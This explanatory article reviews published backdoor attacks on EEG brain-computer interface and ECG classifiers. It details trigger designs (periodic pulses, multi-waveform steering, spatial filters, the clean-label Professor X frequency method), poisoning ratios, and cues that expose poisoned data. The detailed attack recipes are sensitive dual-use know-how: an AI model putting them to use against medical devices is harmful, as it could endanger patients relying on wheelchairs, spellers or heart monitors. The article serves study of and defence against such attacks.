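# Backdoors in EEG brain-computer interfaces and ECG diagnostic models

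## How machines read EEG and ECG, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the answer the model gives when the trigger is present. Most research on backdoor attacks concerns images, but since about 2020 a few research groups have planted backdoors in models that read electrical signals from the brain (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) and the heart (the electrocardiogram, or ECG).

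Such models are used to steer assistive devices and detect dangerous heart rhythms, so a wrong output could hurt someone. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) built the first backdoor for EEG models in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*. They raised the hypothetical risk that an attacker could make a wheelchair drive its user into danger, or make a brain-controlled "speller" type the wrong letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may have no other way to write. For the heart, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, describe a hypothetical attack in which a fooled algorithm causes an implanted defibrillator to deliver painful, unnecessary shocks or interrupt therapy the patient needs.

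### From skin to decision

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed activity of very large numbers of neurons. The skull and skin weaken this signal, which typically measures 10 to 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the scalp. ECG electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up a stronger signal, because heart muscle fires in one coordinated wave with every beat and there is no skull in the way. The tallest spike of a normal beat reaches about 1,000 microvolts. A stray voltage of 20 microvolts is therefore as large as much of the EEG signal, but only about 2% of an ECG spike.

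ECG is also easier than EEG for a person to check. Any cardiologist can recognize the shape of a heartbeat on an ECG. Neurologists read clinical EEG by eye, for instance to find seizures, but Meng and colleagues note that people who work with brain-computer interfaces seldom look at the raw traces, and that it is hard to tell by looking whether a piece of EEG is valid.

EEG and ECG signals are processed in much the same way. An electrode picks up a voltage at the skin, and an amplifier magnifies the difference between that electrode and a reference. A digitiser measures the result hundreds or thousands of times a second. Filters remove frequencies that carry little useful information. Software then cuts the stream into short pieces, and a classifier labels each one. An EEG piece is a trial, usually one to two seconds long, while an ECG piece may be a single beat or a strip of many seconds.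 Every stage changes the signal, including any trigger in it.

In one dataset that Meng and colleagues used, for example, the digitiser recorded 15 channels of EEG at 512 measurements a second. The researchers reduced that to 128, kept only the frequencies between 8 and 30 Hz, extracted the stretch from 2.5 to 4.25 seconds after a prompt on the screen, and rescaled the values to a standard range. The classifier therefore receives a grid of 15 rows and 224 columns, 3,360 numbers in all, rather than the raw recording, and assigns it one of two labels.

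In a brain-computer interface (BCI), the label then becomes a command to a device. IpsiHand, a stroke rehabilitation system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, works in roughly this way. According to Healthcare Dive, electrodes on the head record the EEG, a tablet analyses it, and a wireless robotic brace moves the patient's hand.

### What the classifiers have to recognise

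Three BCI tasks recur in the experiments on EEG backdoors.

The P300 is a rise in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event that they were waiting for. A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a grid of letters, picks the row and the column that evoke the largest P300, and types the letter where they cross. A classifier decides whether each flash included the letter the user wanted. Error-related negativity is the brain's response to a mistake. After a speller shows the user its chosen letter, the EEG in the next second or so differs depending on whether the letter was right. A classifier that detects this difference could let the speller correct itself.

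In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a hand or the feet, with no need for a flashing screen. This changes activity over the part of the brain that controls the movement, which is the left hemisphere for the right hand and the middle of the head for the feet. Wheelchair control and hand rehabilitation after a stroke can both use this signal.

Meng and colleagues took one public dataset for each task.

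| Task | People | Channels | Frequencies kept | Piece cut out as a trial | The two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 8 | 32 | 1–40 Hz | first second after each image | target, non-target |
| Error-related negativity | 16 | 56 | 1–40 Hz | first 1.3 seconds after feedback | good feedback, bad feedback |
| Motor imagery | 14 | 15 | 8–30 Hz | 2.5 to 4.25 seconds after the prompt | right hand, both feet |

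The usual ECG task has four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular quivering of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms, and noise. Wu and colleagues describe a network that sorts 9- to 60-second recordings from a personal heart monitor into these classes, with an average accuracy of 88% on the first three.

Many of the models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters along the input and combine their outputs. EEGNet is a compact convolutional network for EEG, with two convolutional blocks followed by a classification block. Common spatial patterns, an older method for motor imagery, computes weighted sums of the channels and passes them to a simple classifier. It chooses the weights so that each sum varies strongly in one class and weakly in the other.

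EEG classifiers are not very accurate on people whose data they weren't trained on. In Meng and colleagues' tests on such people, an EEGNet trained on clean data labelled roughly 63 to 67% of trials correctly, depending on the task. Random guessing would get 50% on the motor imagery data, where the two classes were equally common. Users already expect mistakes from such a system, so they may be more likely to overlook the ones an attacker causes.

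Some medical products already use models of this general kind. The FDA (2025) cleared DeepRhythmAI, cloud software from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics that uses convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) to find atrial fibrillation and other abnormal rhythms in adults' ECGs. The software analyzes one- or two-lead recordings made on other companies' devices, and a health professional reviews its findings. It may not be used as the only means of diagnosis, or in life-support or ECG alarm systems.

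The FDA (2025) cleared version 2.0 of autoSCORE, an EEG product by Holberg EEG of Norway, seven weeks before DeepRhythmAI. Natus' product page, *autoSCORE™ AI-powered EEG Analysis*, describes it as a deep-learning tool that flags clinically relevant abnormalities. The FDA (2026) gives its intended use in a later letter clearing a comparable product by Ceribell. autoSCORE estimates how likely a stretch of EEG is to be abnormal, sorts the abnormalities into types, and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. With both autoSCORE and DeepRhythmAI, a person reviews the model's label before any treatment, whereas a brain-controlled wheelchair acts on the model's output without that review.

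### The formal definition

Suppose that a model's designer has a training set of $N$ labelled samples, $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$. The attacker has a much smaller number $M$ of ordinary samples $a_j$ in the same format. The attacker chooses a trigger $k$ and a target class $t$, adds the trigger to each of those samples, and labels all of them $t$. The designer, who suspects nothing, trains on the combined set

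$$D' = D \cup \{(a_j + k,\; t)\}_{j=1}^{M}.$$

The attacker does not need to see $D$ or know what kind of classifier the designer will train. Meng and colleagues write $g(a_j, k)$ instead of the sum in the formula here, because a trigger can be inserted into a signal in other ways, but in their own experiments $g$ is plain addition.

The poisoning ratio measures how much of the training data the attacker has poisoned. Meng and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean training samples, while other researchers include the poisoned samples in the denominator. The difference is small but can confuse comparisons. The motor imagery experiment had 160 poisoned trials and 1,664 clean ones, so the ratio is 9.6% by the first method and 8.8% by the second.

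Two numbers measure whether the attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test samples from other classes that the model puts in the target class once they carry the trigger. The attacker needs a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to what the model would have had without the poison. Neither is enough alone, because a model that puts every input in the target class has an attack success rate of 100% but is so inaccurate that its owner would soon discard it, and a model with no backdoor can also have good clean accuracy.

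Meng and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by a narrow period pulse, a train of short rectangular pulses. With the strongest version of this trigger on the P300 task, an EEGNet trained on clean data classified 0.7% of triggered non-target trials as targets. Training on poisoned data raised that to 98.4% but lowered clean accuracy only from 66.8% to 66.5%, a drop too small to notice in ordinary use.

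### Why the model learns the trigger

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples. A real P300 varies from person to person and from one flash to the next, and other brain activity partly obscures it. The trigger has the same shape and the same label in every poisoned sample. A model that learns to detect the trigger classifies those samples correctly and makes almost no extra errors on clean samples, because the pattern hardly ever occurs there. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between patterns from the brain and patterns from an attacker, because both predict the label.

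Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked this out exactly for a very small model. Their data are two clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction $p$ of one cloud, moves each point a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives it the other cloud's label. The model is a single unit,

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2 + c,$$

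and the sign of $f$ is its answer. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second responds to how far the input lies along one direction $u$, whichever way it points.

Training on clean data sets $\beta$ to exactly zero, so the squared term has no effect. With poisoned data, if $u$ lines up with the trigger and $p$ is small, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $p\alpha^2$. An input that carries the trigger lies about $\alpha$ along $u$, so the squared term acts as a trigger detector and pushes the input towards the target class by an amount proportional to $p\alpha^4$. A purely linear model can only tilt its boundary, which gives a push proportional to $p\alpha^2$. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order $p^2$, which is negligible when $p$ is small.

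These exponents determine how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons less data. To keep the same attack success rate with a hundredth of the poisoned data, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong on the linear model, but only about three times as strong on the model with the squared term. Seddik and Seddik conclude that the capacity to learn new features, which makes neural networks work well, also makes them easier to backdoor.

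How far this applies to EEG and ECG is uncertain. The analysis assumes that the model has already learned the trigger's direction, and its tests used synthetic data and standard image collections, not signals from the body. The EEG results fit the analysis only loosely. Meng and colleagues also attacked two traditional methods that end in a linear classifier. The one built on common spatial patterns was less vulnerable than the neural networks, but the other was about as vulnerable as they were. The basic mechanism does carry over, because it depends only on a repeated pattern and a label that goes with it.

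### Evasion attacks, and the access that a backdoor needs

Before 2020, every published attack on EEG-based BCIs was an evasion attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input without interfering with its training, usually by calculating a tiny change that pushes that input over the model's decision boundary. Wu and colleagues report an evasion attack on an ECG classifier that changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings the model had originally classified correctly. Two medical specialists could not see the alterations.

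Wu and colleagues list four constraints that made early evasion attacks on BCIs hard to deliver. The attacker must calculate a new change for each trial and a different one for each channel, must know the whole trial before calculating anything, and must know exactly when the trial starts. The third is hardly feasible with a live signal, since the trial is over by the time the attacker has seen it. A backdoor avoids all four because the attacker chooses one simple pattern in advance and relies on training to make the model respond to it. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues called Meng and colleagues' attack the most practical one on BCIs to date, though the two papers share an author, Dongrui Wu. Wu and colleagues also report that evasion attacks had been getting more practical. A later attack on spellers that read the brain's response to flickering light needed only a square wave at the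 right frequency, added at any moment, and no access to training.

A backdoor's simplicity at the moment of use has a price, which is that the attacker needs access twice.

An attacker first needs access to training. An insider who collects or processes the data, or develops the classifier, already has it. An outsider can publish a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to train on it. Meng and colleagues add that public EEG datasets usually require registration, so the publisher may learn who the victims are.

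The second kind of access the attacker needs is to the live signal, when they want the wrong answer. Without it, a model with poisoned training data behaves normally. The trigger also has little effect on a model whose training data wasn't poisoned. In most of Meng and colleagues' tests on such models, it sent only a few per cent of trials to the target class, although the strongest pulses worked 28% of the time on one larger network in the error-related task. The attacker has to add the pattern to the voltage from the patient's skin, or to the data at a later stage, and the pattern has to survive every stage between there and the classifier. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by using a computer to add their pulses to existing recordings, and left the hardware to later work.

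## The narrow period pulse attack on EEG classifiers

Meng and colleagues published their study as a preprint in November 2020 and as a journal article in May 2023. Both versions use the same trigger, but the experiments differ too much for their numbers to be mixed. For the article, the researchers halved the share of poisoned data and replaced the two-class motor imagery dataset with a four-class one, keeping the other two datasets.

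| | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio in the main tests | 10% | 5% |
| People in the motor imagery data | 14 | 9 |
| Imagined movements | right hand, both feet | left hand, right hand, feet, tongue |
| Motor imagery channels | 15 | 22 |
| Motor imagery frequencies kept | 8–30 Hz | 4–40 Hz |
| Motor imagery trial | 2.5 to 4.25 seconds after the prompt | 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the prompt |

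### The pulse

Three numbers set the shape of a narrow period pulse. The amplitude $a$ is the height of each pulse, the period $T$ is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, and the duty cycle $d$ is the share of each period for which the pulse is on. If $n$ is the number of whole periods that have passed by time $t$, the signal is

$$N(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } t - nT < dT, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

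In the standard setting, $T$ is 0.2 seconds and $d$ is 10%, so each pulse lasts 20 milliseconds and there are five pulses a second. The classifiers received data at 128 samples a second, so a period spans 25.6 samples and a pulse spans about 2.6. Each pulse therefore raises two or three consecutive samples and leaves the next 23 or so unchanged. A one-second P300 trial contains five pulses, and a two-second motor imagery trial contains ten.

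The researchers set the pulse amplitude to a percentage of the EEG voltage's standard deviation, which they calculated for each channel and then averaged over the channels. If the average standard deviation were 20 microvolts, for example, a 20% pulse would be 4 microvolts high. The low, middle and high amplitudes were 10%, 20% and 30% for the error-related data, 30%, 40% and 50% for motor imagery, and 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5% for P300.

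These percentages, which make the P300 pulses look tiny, are a poor guide to how strongly the trigger stands out to the classifier. Meng and colleagues note that the raw signals differed greatly in size between datasets, possibly because of the hardware and the type of experiment. Raw EEG can also contain slow drifts much larger than the brain activity, which inflate the standard deviation until a filter removes them. If the P300 recordings had such drifts, a pulse that was 1% of the raw signal could be a far larger share of the filtered signal.

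A pulse that repeats exactly has all its energy at multiples of $1/T$, apart from a constant offset. The component at frequency $n/T$ has the amplitude

$$\frac{2a}{\pi n}\,\lvert \sin(\pi n d) \rvert .$$

In the standard setting, the pulse's frequency components lie at 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on. Their amplitude is about $0.20a$ at 5 Hz and about $0.13a$ at 25 Hz, and it is zero at 50 Hz. Most of the pulse therefore lies in the band that EEG classifiers use, and the usual filters can't remove it without also removing the brain activity.

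This regularity could also make the trigger detectable. Meng and colleagues plotted trials before and after poisoning and concluded that the poisoned ones looked like normal EEG. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Professor X* that the pulse is not stealthy, because it markedly changes the signal's frequency distribution and so produces trials unlike any real EEG. They had a reason to stress this weakness, since they were proposing a rival trigger, but the formula supports them. Someone glancing at the traces might well miss a pulse of a few microvolts, but averaging the spectra of many poisoned trials could reveal peaks 5 Hz apart.

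### Poison from one person, tests on others

The experiments imitate an attacker who contributes one person's recordings to a training set. The researchers picked a person at random from the dataset and poisoned some of that person's trials. They then held out one of the remaining people for testing and trained the classifier on the others' clean trials plus the poisoned ones. They repeated this until each remaining person had been the test person once. They ran the whole procedure ten times, each time picking again at random whose trials to poison.

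These are the numbers for a single run in the article, with the total number of runs:

| Dataset | Clean training trials | Poisoned trials | Test trials | Runs | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | about 2,750 | about 137 | 340 | 150 | good feedback |
| Motor imagery | 4,032 | 202 | 576 | 80 | right hand |
| P300 | about 7,250 | about 363 | about 3,300 | 70 | target |

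In the P300 and error-related data, one class is much more common than the other. The researchers discarded trials of the more common class from the training data until the two were balanced. They measured clean accuracy as the average of the accuracies on each class, so that a model couldn't score well by always predicting the more common class.

The attack succeeds in this design only if a model learns the trigger from one person's EEG and recognises it in another's, as it would have to in practice. But the design also favours the attacker, because the person who supplied the poison took part in the same experiment as everyone else and wore the same equipment. Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data format, the meaning of the labels and the typical voltage, and can produce similar recordings. An outsider with a different amplifier and electrodes would satisfy that assumption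 less well, and the experiments don't measure how much this would matter.

The researchers attacked two neural networks, EEGNet and DeepCNN, on all three tasks. DeepCNN has more parameters than EEGNet and four convolutional blocks instead of two. They also attacked a traditional method on each task, which was common spatial patterns for motor imagery and xDAWN for the other two. xDAWN computes weighted sums of the channels to bring out an evoked response such as the P300. Both methods used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, for the final decision.

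### How often the attack worked

Meng and colleagues used the attack success rate on models trained on clean data as a baseline. In the preprint, this rate was 0.65% for EEGNet on P300 at the middle amplitude, and training on data that was 10% poisoned raised it to 97.57%. The attack was much weaker against common spatial patterns with logistic regression on motor imagery, where the rate rose only from 0.82% to 20.26%.

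The baseline attack success rates look too low for such weak classifiers. The clean EEGNet classified about 67% of P300 trials correctly. If its errors fell evenly on the two classes, it would call about a third of the non-target trials targets with no trigger at all. That is hard to reconcile with a baseline below 1%, unless the researchers counted only the trials that the model had classified correctly before they added the pulse. This is an inference, because the article's definition of the attack success rate mentions only the true class of the trial. If it is right, the attack raised the share of non-target trials that the model called targets from about a third to nearly all, which is a large increase but smaller than the reported one from 0.65% to 97.57%.

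In the error-related task, strong pulses had a marked effect on DeepCNN even without poisoning, so the backdoor can't explain all of the attack's success there.

Larger pulses gave higher attack success rates. They could also be safer for the attacker, because poisoning with a small pulse sometimes lowered accuracy on clean data. In the preprint, poisoning with the low-amplitude pulse on P300 cut EEGNet's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 56.3%. For xDAWN with logistic regression, it fell from 63.8% to 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing, and a designer would be unlikely to use such a model. These results differ from the description in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, of backdoors as leaving accuracy benchmarks intact until the attacker chooses to use them.

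The likely cause is that the model couldn't detect the faint pulse, so the poisoned trials acted as mislabelled ones. With 10% poison, hundreds of non-target trials were labelled "target", and the model couldn't tell them from the correctly labelled non-target trials. A fainter trigger can therefore make the attack more conspicuous. In the article, Meng and colleagues report clean accuracies very close to the baseline with 5% poison.

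Common spatial patterns with logistic regression also resisted the attack better than the other models in the article. Meng and colleagues do not explain why, but the method keeps only the variance of its weighted sums, and a narrow pulse adds very little variance. A pulse train of amplitude $a$ and duty cycle $d$ has a variance of $a^2 d(1-d)$. At 40% of a channel's standard deviation and a duty cycle of 10%, this is 1.4% of the channel's own variance before filtering. Ordinary variation between trials could easily hide such a small change. A convolutional network, however, can learn a filter that matches the shape of the pulse and combine the filter's responses to ten pulses in 22 channels. The resistance is therefore probably a side effect of discarding the waveform, and the method would be more vulnerable to a trigger with more power.

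### Why the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial starts

Early evasion attacks on BCIs were held back because they needed to see a whole trial in advance. *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, an article on attacks against spellers, points out that attacks on voice commands have the same problem. Meng and colleagues add that a later evasion attack on BCIs removed some of the obstacles but still needed the trial's start time to work best.

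A fixed pulse needs no calculation during the attack, but its effect could still depend on timing. Suppose every poisoned trial has its first pulse in its first three samples. The model could then learn to associate high values in those samples with the target class. An attacker who switches on the pulses during live use doesn't know where the software will cut the signal into trials, so the pulses might instead fall on samples 11 to 13 and 37 to 39, which the model hasn't learned to associate with that class.

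To prevent this, the researchers gave each poisoned trial its own random delay, or phase, $\varphi$:

$$N(t) = \begin{cases} 0, & nT \le t < nT + \varphi \\ a, & nT + \varphi \le t < nT + \varphi + dT \\ 0, & nT + \varphi + dT \le t < (n+1)T. \end{cases}$$

They drew $\varphi$ from the range 0 to $0.8T$ (0 to 160 milliseconds in the standard setting), so each pulse can finish before its period ends.

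The method works because the pulse repeats. If the pulses are already running when a trial begins, only the trial's starting point within a period can vary. Training therefore has to cover only the possible delays within one 0.2-second period. At 128 measurements a second, the range the researchers used contains about 20 positions, so each appears in roughly 18 of the 363 poisoned P300 trials. Because no single sample then reliably indicates the target class, the model does better to learn the shape of the pulse wherever it falls. Convolutional networks are well suited to this because they apply the same filter at every point along the signal.

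Meng and colleagues obtained attack success rates far above the baselines on all three datasets when the pulses had random phases. They present these results in a chart of ten repeats. The figures in the preprint's main table, including the 97.57%, come from pulses that started at the same point in every trial, which is an easier attack than the one that would be used on a live system. Wu and colleagues credit the pulse with removing the need for synchronisation. The random-phase results support this claim but do not show that success stays as high as in the main table.

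Even with a random phase, the attacker must still choose the right trials. In motor imagery, an attacker who wants the wheelchair to turn right can leave the pulses on for as long as the turn should last. A P300 speller, however, types a letter by comparing the responses to many flashes. If every flash seems to be a target, the comparison carries no information and the speller types an arbitrary letter. To type a particular letter, the attacker would have to know when that letter's row and column flash and add the pulses only to those trials. When flashes are less than a second apart, the one-second trials overlap, so a pulse meant for one flash would also appear in the next flash's trial. The study measured the labels of single trials and didn't test whole letters.

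In *Active Poisoning*, a later paper from the same group, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) again gave every poisoned trial its own random phase. They argued that a simple, periodic trigger that works at any phase is more realistic for attacks on a BCI in live use.

### Less poison and inexact pulses

In the article, the researchers varied the poisoning ratio from 1% to 10%. As the ratio rose, the attack success rate climbed steeply, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A ratio of 4% was generally enough for an average success rate of 60% on the error-related data (about 110 poisoned trials) and the motor imagery data (about 160). On P300, a ratio of 1%, or about 70 trials, gave a success rate of 80%. In the preprint, Meng and colleagues had needed a ratio of about 6% to reach 60%. They used a different motor imagery dataset in the article, so it is hard to say whether the attack itself had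 improved.

Meng and colleagues argue that so few poisoned trials are very difficult to detect. That is plausible for someone reading raw traces. But the poisoned trials in these experiments came from one person and always carried the same label, so anyone who tallied the labels by person would find a volunteer whose every trial was labeled "good feedback" or "right hand", depending on the experiment. A careful attacker could mix in clean trials from the other classes, but would have to prepare more data.

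A live attacker may also fail to reproduce the pulse exactly, so the researchers tested pulses that differed from the ones in training. Larger pulses in either the test trials or the poisoned training data raised the success rate. On P300, test pulses between 0.6% and 1.5% of the standard deviation worked about equally well, so an attacker in that range could get the voltage wrong by a factor of two with little effect on the success rate.

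They combined periods of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second with duty cycles of 5%, 10% and 15% to make nine pulses, then tested each one on models trained with each of the nine. When the training and test pulses both had periods of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, success was high even if the two pulses differed. On the error-related and motor imagery data, success was lower when either pulse had a one-second period.

The tolerance suggests that the networks learned to react to short rectangular jumps in general, not to a precise rhythm. Pulses with periods of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds also share many frequencies, since every multiple of 10 Hz is a multiple of 5 Hz. The drop at the longest period may come from having fewer pulses, as a 1.3-second error-related trial holds only one or two. That can't be the whole explanation, because a P300 trial holds only one, and Meng and colleagues mention no similar drop there.

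Tolerance may have a disadvantage for the attacker. Meng and colleagues chose the pulse partly because it resembles common electrical interference. If the model responds to a range of similar pulses, ordinary interference might set off the backdoor and make the owner suspicious. Clean accuracy barely changed, so this was rare in the three datasets, but public research recordings come from controlled experiments, and a home or hospital ward may contain many more sources of interference. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they write that a trigger must be more controllable and repeatable than the artifacts normally found in EEG.

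### A separate trigger for each class

A single trigger lets the attacker push the model towards only one class. For instance, a backdoor that targets "good feedback" could stop a speller from detecting errors, but could not make it reject correct letters. The researchers therefore planted several backdoors in one model, each with its own waveform and target class.

| Dataset | Trigger and target class |
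|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | pulse: good feedback; sine wave: bad feedback |
| Motor imagery | pulse: left hand; sawtooth: right hand; sine wave: tongue; chirp: feet |
| P300 | pulse: target; sawtooth: non-target |

A sawtooth ramps steadily in one direction and then jumps back, and a chirp is a wave whose frequency changes over time. Meng and colleagues report that attack success rates were generally much higher than the baselines for all of these triggers. Common spatial patterns with logistic regression again resisted the attacks well.

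This makes the wheelchair example much more serious. If each imagined movement stands for a direction, an attacker with four triggers can steer the wheelchair, rather than only force the same command repeatedly as with a single trigger. The result also shows that the trigger doesn't have to be rectangular, since a smooth sine wave works too. The waveforms are all simple, repeatable and easy to tell apart.

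More triggers also leave more evidence in the data. Liu and colleagues object that the sawtooth, sine and chirp signals stand out in both the shape of the EEG trace and its frequencies. Someone looking for poisoned data would have four unusual waveforms to find, each tied to one label.

### Weak classifiers and stored recordings

Meng and colleagues consider their clean accuracies fairly high for models tested on new people, but such classifiers detect only weak signs of the user's intention, which a clear artificial pattern may easily override. Many BCIs begin with a calibration session that adapts the model to its user. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on a small amount of data from the test person, accuracy rose and the attack success rate fell, though the backdoor did not disappear. The high success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a well-calibrated system.

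The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 70 P300 runs all use the same eight people, and the 80 motor imagery runs all use the same nine. Repeating the procedure averages out the effect of who supplies the poisoned data, but it can't show how well the attack would work in a larger population. Jiang and colleagues later used the pulse successfully on four EEG datasets and three convolutional networks. Their study extends the finding, but it isn't an independent replication because it shares authors with the original.

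Meng and colleagues added every trigger by computer, so the pulses were ideal, with exactly the same height, sharp edges and perfect alignment between channels. A voltage that reaches real electrodes would probably vary from one electrode to the next and change whenever the person moved. The tests with different amplitudes, periods and duty cycles show that a live pulse needn't be a perfect copy, but those pulses were ideal too. In most of the tests the trigger was also identical in every channel, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the average of all channels would then remove it completely. They found that adding it to only some of the channels avoids this.

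In the 2023 article, Meng and colleagues still only proposed delivering the pulse through electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, much as mains wiring adds a 50 or 60 Hz hum to EEG recordings.

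## EEG triggers made from spatial filters and frequency changes

A narrow period pulse has the same shape whatever the brain is doing, which makes it simple to deliver but leaves regular peaks in the spectrum. Three later designs make the trigger from the EEG itself, either by mixing the channels or by changing the strength of selected frequencies. These triggers are harder to see than a pulse, but also much harder to produce without access to the device's software.

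### A trigger that mixes the channels

A spatial filter replaces each EEG channel with a weighted sum of all the channels at the same moment. If $x$ is a trial with one row per channel, the filter is a square matrix $W$ and the filtered trial is $Wx$. EEG software routinely applies such filters, for example in re-referencing, which subtracts a reference such as the average of all channels from every channel. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a spatial filter as a trigger. The work comes from the group that designed the pulse.

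A made-up example with two channels shows what the filter does. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & -0.20 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter leaves the second channel unchanged. It multiplies the first by 1.05 and subtracts a fifth of the second. If the channels read 10 and 5 microvolts, the first becomes 9.5. If they read −4 and 10 a moment later, it becomes −6.2. The changes are −0.5 and −2.2 microvolts, so the alteration has no fixed waveform to look for. The filter does have a consistent effect on the relationship between the channels. If both have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the correlation to about 0.34 in every trial it is applied to.

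The paper contains two attacks, and only the evasion attack needs an optimised filter. There, the attacker looks for a single $W$ that makes an untampered classifier $f$ fail on as many trials as possible while changing them as little as possible:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[-L\big(f(Wx),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}(Wx,\, x)\right].$$

$L$ measures the classifier's error on the true label $y$, so the minus sign favors filters that increase this error. The second term is the mean squared difference between the filtered and original trials, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To solve this, the attacker needs a trained model and usually follows its gradients.

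For the backdoor, Meng, Jiang and colleagues used a random filter. They started with the identity matrix, which leaves every channel unchanged, and added Gaussian noise to its entries, setting the noise to zero for half the channels. The attacker passes some trials through the filter and labels them with the target class, as with the pulse. The filter does not need to be optimised because the model learns to respond to it during training.

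Later descriptions do not keep this difference clear. The survey *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* calls the backdoor trigger a universal adversarial filter. Liu and colleagues write that the method needs control of the victim's training process, but for a random filter, access to part of the training data is enough. The attacker must also know the number and order of the channels, since a matrix made for one electrode layout would have a different effect on another.

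The researchers tested their attacks on three datasets from different BCI tasks, including P300 and error-related negativity, and report that the attacks were effective. However, for classifiers tested on new people, the paper gives identical figures for xDAWN with logistic regression on the P300 and error-related data, which is probably a copying error.

They illustrated the filter's stealth by plotting EEG before and after filtering. The filter should also be stealthier than the pulse because a weighted sum of channels contains only frequencies already in at least one of them, so it can't produce new peaks as the pulse does. Liu and colleagues' objection that earlier EEG triggers inevitably bring in unnatural frequencies therefore doesn't hold for spatial filters. A defender would do better to compare the correlations between channels, although these also vary with head shape and cap position.

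Liu and colleagues also compared the filter with their own attack. The filter's attack success rate with EEGNet was between 24% and 33% on three tasks, no better than chance. But they adapted the formula for the evasion filter instead of the random backdoor filter, and ran it once for each target class. That formula doesn't include a target class, so the resulting filters may have been too alike for a model to tell apart. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original single-target backdoor.

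### Professor X and poison with correct labels

Liu and colleagues' own attack, Professor X, changes the strength of certain frequencies in some EEG channels without moving the channels. It is a clean-label attack, so every poisoned trial keeps its true label, and it uses a separate trigger for each class.

The attacker first picks one real EEG trial from each class to serve as that class's trigger. A Fourier transform then splits each trial into frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its timing). At the chosen electrodes and frequencies, the attacker moves the amplitude of the trial towards that of the trigger:

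$$A_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{trial}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{trigger}}.$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.8. The phases stay unchanged, and the inverse transform turns the result back into an ordinary trace. For training, the attacker adds the seizure trigger only to trials recorded during seizures, the happy trigger only to trials from happy people, and so on. Once the model is in use, the attacker can add a trigger to a trial of any class to get the answer that matches the trigger.

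Poisoned data is harder to spot when its labels are correct. A neurologist can recognise the spikes and sharp waves of a seizure, so someone reviewing the dataset might notice a calm trace labelled as a seizure, but a clean-label dataset contains no such mismatch. Counting each person's labels wouldn't help either, because the attacker can poison trials of every class and leave their proportions normal. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about image classifiers in *FFCBA*. They say that existing attacks with several target classes all relied on wrong labels, and that most also needed a very high poisoning ratio, which made them easy to detect.

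A model probably learns the trigger, even though it could classify the poisoned trials from their genuine brain activity, because the trigger is more reliable. Suppose that the amplitude at one electrode and frequency averages 10 units in seizure trials, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the trigger's amplitude is 16. After poisoning, the average is 14.8 and the standard deviation is only 0.8. This happens at several hundred combinations of electrode and frequency, so the poisoned trials of a class share a pattern far more regular than anything the brain produces. Training favors using that pattern even though the labels are correct. When the pattern later appears in a trial from another class, the model tends to use it to classify the trial.

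### Choosing the electrodes and frequencies

The attack alters half the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies. There are about $4.65 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose 31 of 62 electrodes, too many to try, so Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually chooses those that score well more often.

A small neural network assigns a number to every electrode and frequency. The program selects the highest-ranked ones, poisons the data accordingly, trains an EEG classifier on it and calculates the score

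$$R = \text{clean accuracy} + 2 \times \text{attack success rate} + 0.3\,d + 0.005\,m.$$

Here $d$ is the smallest gap between any two chosen frequencies and $m$ is the lowest chosen frequency. Rewarding a large $d$ spreads the trigger across the spectrum, so a filter is less likely to remove all of it. Rewarding a large $m$ pushes the trigger towards high frequencies, where Liu and colleagues expect people to mistake it for noise. The program ran for 250 rounds, although about 50 were enough to find a good choice. With EEGNet, the search took 1.8 to 5.2 hours, depending on the dataset.

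This search assumes access that a malicious data provider, the attacker in the paper's threat model, might not have. Every round trains a classifier on other people's clean data as well as the poisoned data, so the attacker needs the victim's dataset or a good substitute. The published algorithm also chooses electrodes and frequencies by their performance on the test set, which can make the final success rates higher than they would be on new data.

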